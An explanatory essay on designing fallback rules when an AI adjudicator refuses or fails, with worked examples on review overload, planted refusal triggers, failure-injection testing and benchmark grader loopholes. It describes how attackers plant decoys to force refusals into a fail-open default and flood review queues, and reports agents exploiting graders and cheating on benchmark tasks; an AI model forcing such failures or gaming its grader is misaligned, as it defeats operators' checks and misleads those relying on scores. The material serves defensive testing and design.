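Switching to a different adjudicator may help when the first one can't handle the material. But the switch benefits the party that expects to do better with the replacement. This rule therefore suits cases where the operator has tested both adjudicators on similar material, including material that makes the first one fail, and found that they give similar results.

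Falling back on another language model may help less than it seems, because models tend to err on the same questions. In the betting experiment described earlier, Kota found that the three models' errors had correlations of 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 would mean no link and 1 would mean that they always erred together. If two models are each wrong on 18% of questions and the correlation is 0.6, the second is wrong on about 67% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 18% if their errors were independent. These figures don't cover refusals, because Kota's models had to answer Yes or No, but the planted documents described earlier also made several models refuse at once. A person, or a simple program with fixed rules, is less likely to fail on the same cases as the first model.

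### Human review and its limited capacity

Most advice about non-answers recommends sending the case to a person, because people can usually read the text that made the model refuse. This works well when cases are few and a mistake would have serious consequences. It benefits parties that expect a person to be more generous than the adjudicator, and parties that gain from the delay.

Review can also make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers for an environmental classifier that was 92.7% accurate on its own. Passing its doubtful cases to a reviewer who was 95% accurate raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but a reviewer who was 90% accurate lowered it to 91.3%. These cases were chosen as if the reviewer were always right. Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes when choosing cases reduced the losses but couldn't make up for a poor reviewer.

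*READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use. The method tests the agent and its reviewers together, because the share of cases sent to review doesn't show what happens to them. It also distinguishes correctly finding that the evidence is inconclusive from deciding to involve a person. Platforms that settle bets need this distinction too, because human voters can't answer a question for which no evidence exists.

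Reviewers can also run out of time. Suppose that a system handles 10,000 cases a day and its staff can review 200.

| Share of non-answers | Cases for review | Left over | Chance that a given case goes unreviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

When 1% of cases get non-answers, the staff have time to spare. At 5%, 300 cases a day go to the last default, which the designers may hardly have considered because the reviewers used to keep up. An attacker can cause this overload. For example, if the system normally gets 100 non-answers a day and its last default is to allow, an attacker might submit ten malicious files with decoys. The staff would read all ten. But if the attacker also submits 390 harmless files that cause refusals, there are 500 cases to review and the staff have time for only 200. If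 they choose at random, about six of the malicious files get through.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant-payment systems, includes a default of this kind. The system can hold a suspicious payment for a limited time. If no analyst looks at the alert before the hold expires, the payment goes through and can't simply be reversed.

Letting the cases wait doesn't solve the problem, because the queue grows by 300 a day, and each further abstention does more harm when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for consulting an expert depend on the state of the queue, whereas Chow's rule, described in the previous section, uses a fixed penalty. An operator who followed this approach would let the classifier decide more doubtful cases by itself when the staff were busy. That is sensible when the extra work arrives by chance, but it gives someone who wants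 a doubtful case to avoid review a reason to fill the queue.

Staff under pressure may also work faster and less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Even if an operator's rule requires human approval for every held case, the system is in effect fail-open if tired reviewers approve nearly everything.

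Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, hiring enough people to double capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. An attacker can increase the work in an afternoon. Naito proposes capping the work admitted for review, measured by countable features such as the number of pages, and sending anything above the cap through a slower route. In one version, each person waits longer as they submit more. The proposal is theoretical, and its figures rest on assumed growth rates. A similar limit would stop one account from using up all 200 reviews, but it would also delay an honest person with many unusual cases, and someone with enough accounts could get around it.

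The operator also has to decide which cases the staff should read. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends considering how likely the AI's output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix it, how much harm it could do and how long it would take to review. In a test where reviewers could check 20% of the outputs, this method did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, given the test's assumptions about which errors people could fix. Attackers can try to get around any fixed ranking by making their cases look unimportant. Reserving some reviews for a random sample would give every case a chance of being read.

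Some cases will still reach the last default, and attackers will try to send more there. If that default favours the party that can stop the adjudicator from answering, the earlier stages only make the attack harder. The safest default is usually one that would be acceptable if every case ended there.

### Penalties for causing the failure

A penalty is suitable when the operator can tell who caused the failure and can scale the penalty with the stakes. In Augur's revised white paper, a market's creator puts up a *creation bond* and loses it if the reporter they chose doesn't report within 24 hours. The first other person to report then receives the bond as a stake on their answer, and keeps it only if that answer becomes final.

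Peterson and colleagues also describe how a side bet could make the bond ineffective. If people can bet on whether any chosen reporter will miss the deadline, a reporter can buy cheap shares in Yes and then say nothing. This is profitable if the winnings exceed the bond. The amounts could be tiny, since the chosen reporter in the 2019 ether market had staked just over $5, according to Binance.

Courts penalise a party that makes evidence disappear. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop. The apprentice removed the stones and returned only the empty socket, so the jury couldn't tell what the jewel had been worth. The Court of King's Bench told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best jewels. Hiding the stones could then never save the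 goldsmith money, because the fallback was the worst verdict he could have received.

Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence *spoliation*. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona used a definition that also covers material alteration, which is closer to adding a trigger to a file. For electronic records, US federal courts now follow Rule 37(e), which *Amended Rule 37(e)* reproduces. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep information that it should have kept, and the information can't be replaced, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" to the other side. The court can presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

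*Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether negligence was enough for that presumption, and that the change doesn't apply to physical evidence. According to the rule's official note, quoted in Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*, careless people lose helpful evidence as well as harmful, so a careless loss doesn't show that the evidence was bad for them.

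The same reasoning applies to an AI scanner's refusals. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, and that the scanner refuses 30 of the malicious files because of decoys and 99 of the harmless ones by accident. A refused file then has a 23% chance of being malicious, compared with 1% for files in general. That justifies holding the file until someone checks it, but an operator who banned everyone whose file was refused would be wrong about three times out of four.

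Adverse inference is less useful in AI cases when nobody knows who controlled the material. The goldsmith had the stones, and a modern litigant has a duty to keep records and can be asked what happened to them. But a software package or shared document may have passed through many hands before an adjudicator refused to read it.

### Triggers planted by an opponent

A penalty also gives an opponent a reason to plant the trigger in your file. Suppose that the operator decides the case against whoever seems to have caused the failure, and that B hides a trigger in A's file. The operator traces it to B with probability d and otherwise blames A. B therefore wins with probability 1 − d, compared with 1 − p from an ordinary verdict. Leaving aside the cost of planting it, the trick pays whenever

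d < p.

In the $1,000 dispute, the operator would have to trace the trigger correctly at least 80% of the time to remove the incentive. If A had a 95% chance of winning, that threshold would rise to 95%, so the parties with the strongest cases are the most vulnerable. An operator who always blamed the owner of the file would give B $1,000, twice B's share under the even split that the penalty was meant to improve on.

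The risk depends on who can add to the file. Only the student writes a supervised exam essay, but strangers can post reviews under a product listing, and a software package may include code from dozens of people. An operator can record who supplied each part, remove the part that caused the refusal and run the case again. If the trigger was in a customer's review, the seller still gets a verdict and the reviewer gains nothing. The operator can then penalize only accounts that repeatedly submit such triggers, much as Powell looked for a series of improper questions in the rug trial.

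Removing a part is safe only if the verdict doesn't depend on it. If the trigger is in the payment clause of a contract, a person has to read the clause.

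## Testing a fallback rule

Software doesn't always follow the fallback rule its designers chose. The two guards in Gemini CLI, for example, never took effect. A team can find such mistakes by making its own system fail on purpose, and can then work out who would benefit from each failure.

### Listing the ways a verdict can go missing

The team should follow a case from submission to outcome and list each point where the system could fail to produce a verdict, including the steps before and after the call to the model, which are easy to forget. It should record what the system returns at each point and what it ought to return.

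For example, a grader may never start. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this had happened on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. In one of HAL's tests, tau-bench, an agent handles a simulated airline customer's request, such as changing a flight. A grader then compares the airline's database with the correct one, but only if the conversation formally ends. HAL's Generalist agent often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that ending, so the grader scored only 51% of its attempts and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing attempts, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its gap with an agent built specially for the test.

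A grader can also run without the information it needs. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, a faulty setup left one task's grader without a correct answer to compare outputs against. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), this grader accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. The task's average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% in the next version.

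### Causing each failure on purpose

*Failure injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system handles it. The team should do this in a test copy, with no real users or money involved.

| What fails | How to cause it | A mistake to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code around the model | Raise an exception before the model call, then after it | A starting value becomes the outcome |
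| The deadline | Delay the reply past the limit | The case goes through while the model is still working |
| The format | Return an empty reply, "Deny." or "3 or 4" | The program extracts a verdict that the model didn't give |
| The model's willingness to answer | Substitute a recorded refusal | The log lists a success |
| The input | Cut the file off before the decisive part | The model gives an ordinary verdict on half a case |
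| The answer key | Delete it | Every entry passes |
| The backup | Make the second adjudicator fail too | The case never gets an outcome |

A simulated refusal has to take the same form as the provider's real ones. Some real refusals arrive as errors and others as ordinary successful responses, so a test that only raises an exception covers just the first kind.

Cutting the input short differs from the other tests because the model usually still gives a verdict. A scanner that reads only the first half of a file may call it safe when the harmful code is in the second half. The system should record how much of the case the model read and treat a partial reading as a non-answer.

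The team should try each failure on one case that deserves to pass and one that doesn't. If it tried a timeout only on a harmless file, a system that wrongly failed open would let the file through and appear to work. The test can be short:

```
for fault in [exception, timeout, unreadable, refusal, truncated]:
    for case in [good_case, bad_case]:
        result = run(case, fault)
        check(result.outcome == written_rule[fault])
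        check(result.verdict == "none")
        check(result.reason == fault)
```

The last two checks are there because a "blocked" outcome can mean that the model either judged a file harmful or timed out.

Logging a warning may not be enough. Liu describes a program that rescored four old files from a later version of tau-bench, but rebuilt the test environment without the simulated customer's tools. Each call to one of those tools failed with a warning, but the program carried on and printed scores 59 to 82 points lower than before. Liu recommends stopping when too many calls fail, and publishing the share of attempts that reached the grader next to every score.

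Faults can also occur partway through a long task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes tests that inject seven kinds of fault, including timeouts and partial responses, with a chance of up to 50% at each step. At 10% per step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault. The tests use fixed random seeds, which make the random choices repeatable, so a team can compare two versions of a system under matching conditions.

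### Submitting an empty entry

The next test is to submit a blank form, an empty file or an agent that does nothing, and see what outcome it gets. The best-known result comes from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois. According to the published summary of Kang's talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025), a do-nothing agent beats o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on tau-bench.

The group's paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of a second set about online shopping. OpenAI's results for o3-mini at its high setting are 32.4% and 57.6%. The claim is therefore true of the airline tasks, by about three tasks out of 50, but not of the shopping tasks.

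In the talk, Kang named a different model, o4-mini-high. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists that model at 56% in one run and 18% in another, so whether it beats an agent that does nothing depends on the setup. The lower score apparently came from the Generalist agent, whose attempts often went ungraded.

Doing nothing passes because some customers ask for something the airline doesn't allow, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An idle agent also leaves it unchanged. If another agent scores 50%, it may have passed all 19 of the tasks that an idle agent passes and only 6 of the other 31. (The airline tasks have other problems too. HAL's page on the *τ-bench (airline, original)* set lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50.)

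This also makes the Generalist's corrected score less impressive. Most of its gain came from tasks where leaving the database unchanged is enough. On tasks that required changing the database, its success rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

The size of the problem varies across task sets. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty entry passed 5 of 115 shopping tasks (about 4%), close to the 6% in the earlier paper.

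Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for developers of AI agent tests. They recommend that developers publish the scores of trivial agents, including one that does nothing, and supply an automatic solver to show that a correct solution can pass. Developers who use a language-model judge should also have evidence that it is accurate and consistent, and should design it to resist manipulation. In a test called WebArena, one judge accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A". Of the ten benchmarks the researchers assessed, seven had flawed tasks, seven had unreliable grading and none met every reporting standard.

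The checklist also recommends stopping an evaluation when an outside service fails. That is sensible for a benchmark, but if a live system followed the same rule, anyone who could make the service fail could halt every case.

Testers should submit both an empty entry and one that answers a few easy cases and leaves the rest blank, because the empty entry can't reveal every problem with missing answers. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of tau-bench it adapted retries an empty or malformed reply up to three times, then drops the attempt from the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted the dropped attempts as failures, it scored 28.7%. An entirely empty entry would not have shown this inflated score, because it would have left no attempts to average.

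### Making small changes to correct entries

Testers can find subtler mistakes by starting with a correct entry and changing one thing. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, did this with two tests of AI agents. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps, for example to request payments. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and order items in business software. Before the grader ran, a separate check of the stored data established what the altered entry had done.

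Some alterations left the work undone or wrong, for instance by reporting success when nothing had been saved. The graders rejected 252 of these 261 entries. The other nine were harmless because the field that Abrich left out already contained the right value.

The graders did worse when an entry completed the task and also did something extra. AppWorld's grader passed six entries that sent a payment request twice or added a song to a queue twice. WorkArena's grader passed all 36 valid entries that filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned.

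The WorkArena mistake is a fail-open rule that is hard to see. A script on the page records any change to an unrelated field, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the record. The grader treats a missing record as no change. Running the grader after every field caught many of the altered entries, but it still passed all eight in which the agent filled in a text or reference field last. Abrich then stored the record outside the page, and the repaired grader rejected all 12 altered entries and accepted all 12 correct ones. The test needed the correct entries because a grader that rejected everything would also have caught every altered one.

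Abrich wrote the alterations after reading the graders' code, so the counts show that the loopholes exist but not how common they are. Abrich couldn't complete or verify another 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons, and recorded them as unresolved rather than as passes or rejections. A team should do the same with its own tests that can't be completed or verified.

A simpler check can run automatically whenever an AI writes a new grader. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have the AI rewrite a grader once if it crashes or accepts an entry known to be wrong, such as a task's untouched starting state. They keep the new version only if it passes the same check. When they compare graders, they count a missing verdict as an error, so a grader can't improve its score by returning no verdict on difficult cases.

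### Checking whether a failure pays

Once the team knows what the system really returns, it can apply the inequality from the first section to each interested party.

Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to decide whether a seller must refund a buyer's $80. If the model gives no verdict within two days, the buyer gets the refund automatically. Each verdict costs the marketplace an average of $2 in appeals.

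| Interested party | Expected result of a verdict | Result of the fallback | Gain from a non-answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer with a 30% chance of winning | +$24 | +$80 | +$56 |
| Buyer with a 95% chance of winning | +$76 | +$80 | +$4 |
| Seller in the 30% case | −$24 | −$80 | −$56 |
| Marketplace | −$2 | $0 | +$2 |

A buyer with a weak case has the most to gain, so testers should play that buyer, using only the access a real buyer has. They could try very long complaints, damaged photographs and contradictory dates. If the marketplace scores testers by the money they would have made, they will concentrate on failures that a real buyer would want to cause. The marketplace's own $2 gain is small, but over thousands of cases it weakens the incentive to fix timeouts.

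Testers can cause a refusal without writing about weapons by programming the test copy to refuse a made-up phrase. This shows what happens after a refusal, but not how often real forbidden text would cause one. The phrase should work only in the test copy, because strangers have used Anthropic's public test string to stop other people's systems.

AI models can do some of this testing. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe an audit of 1,968 tasks in which an attacker who knew only the task description could cheat on 16%. An automated fixer then blocked the exploits, while a solver checked that honest solutions still passed. The audit looked for undeserved passes, but a team could have models try to cause non-answers instead.

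### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none causes a non-answer. If the true rate were 1%, they would see no failures about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A grader that crashes once in ten thousand answers would complete 300 trials without a crash 97% of the time.

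The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Abrich tested several variants of each task, and in 107 of 109 groups every variant got the same verdict. If a team's 300 trials are three variants of each of 100 cases, and the variants of each case always get the same verdict, the team effectively has 100 trials and the limit rises to about 3%. The limit also applies only to the methods the testers tried, and a real attacker may find a better one.

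A team needs more data to tell whether one group's failure rate is higher than another's. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constant 7.85 gives the test 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference) at a 5% significance level (the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference). For rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 765, and a slightly more exact version gives about 770.

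| Rate in the first group | Rate in the second group | Cases needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 3% | About 770 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 10% | About 100 |

### Why the overall failure rate is the wrong alarm

Many operators would set an alarm on the share of all cases that end without a verdict. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month, and in 100 of them the submitter would gain from the fallback.

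| Month | Failures among the 100 who gain | Failures among the other 9,900 | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 99 | 1.00% |
| Some people force failures | 20 | 99 | 1.19% |
| The same, after a bug fix | 20 | 50 | 0.70% |
| An outage, with nobody forcing failures | 3 | 297 | 3.00% |

The alarm goes off only for the outage. An ordinary month would usually have 80 to 120 failures by chance alone, so the 119 in the second month wouldn't stand out. In the third month the overall rate falls, and the operator may take this as good news even though a fifth of the people who gain from the fallback are getting it.

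Comparing the two groups gives a much clearer signal. In the second month, 20% of cases in the first group fail, compared with 1% in the second group. The outage, by contrast, raises both rates to 3%. A group of 100 is still too small to reveal a rise from 1% to 3%, so the operator may have to combine several months of data.

The operator has to decide who gains without looking at which cases failed. On a betting market, it can use each trader's holdings and the price before the dispute began. In training, it can compare crash rates between tasks where the model's other attempts mostly fail and tasks where they mostly succeed.

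### Finding the cause of a higher rate

People who gain from the fallback may have more failures even if nobody is cheating, because weak cases are often hard to judge. Suppose a model times out on 5% of long cases and 0.5% of short ones, whoever submits them. If 80% of the gainers' cases are long, compared with 20% of everyone else's, the failure rates will be 4.1% and 1.4%. Comparing long cases only with long ones, and short with short, would remove the difference. The operator can't make this correction for a feature it didn't record, such as confusing evidence.

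The operator can test a suspicious case directly by removing the suspected trigger and running the case again. One successful run proves little, because a model's replies vary. But if the original fails in 14 of 20 runs and the edited version in 1 of 20, the removed text almost certainly caused most of the failures. The operator should also try removing a harmless passage of the same length instead, in case any shorter version would have worked.

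Luo and colleagues use a similar method to test repairs. They replay a recorded exploit in a rebuilt copy of the task, changing only the repair. In one case the repair stopped the recorded exploit, but an agent could still reach the hidden answer by another route, so they also run fresh attempts. A team that blocks one refusal phrase should likewise let its testers start again and look for others.

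Finding the trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. A security researcher's report might quote a malware decoy, and a customer might paste in a long email without knowing the length limit. Luo and colleagues separate passes that an agent didn't earn from deliberate violations. To call a violation deliberate, they require evidence that shows how the agent cheated, that it meant to, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. Even with these definitions, two of the researchers sorted 39 runs independently and agreed on only 31. In a live system, better evidence of intent would be an unusual phrase that appears in several of an account's weak cases but none of its strong ones.
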